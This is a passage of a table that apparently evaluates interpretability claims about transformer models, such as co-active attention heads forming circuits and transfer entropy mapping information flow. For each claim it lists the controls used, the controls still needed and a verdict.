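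| Groups of co-active heads are circuits in two dense models (Xu) | Ablation against five random sets | More random sets; a task the intact model can do in the artificial test; patching between heads | Supported that the groups matter, untested that their heads work together |
| A group of co-active heads is a circuit in a mixture-of-experts model (Xu) | Random divisions of the texts | None needed, since ablation gave the opposite result | Contradicted |
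| Related models have functional networks with similar activity (Liu and colleagues) | Comparison with unrelated models | Removal of trends with token position | Supported, but not a routing claim |
| Transfer entropy can map flows between a transformer's components (Barham) | None named in the abstract | Conditioning on shared signals; forbidden links; intervention | Untested |
| The entropy change from masking a layer measures directed transfer (*MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*) | Intervention on the source layer | A measure of changes that leave the entropy the same | Untested |
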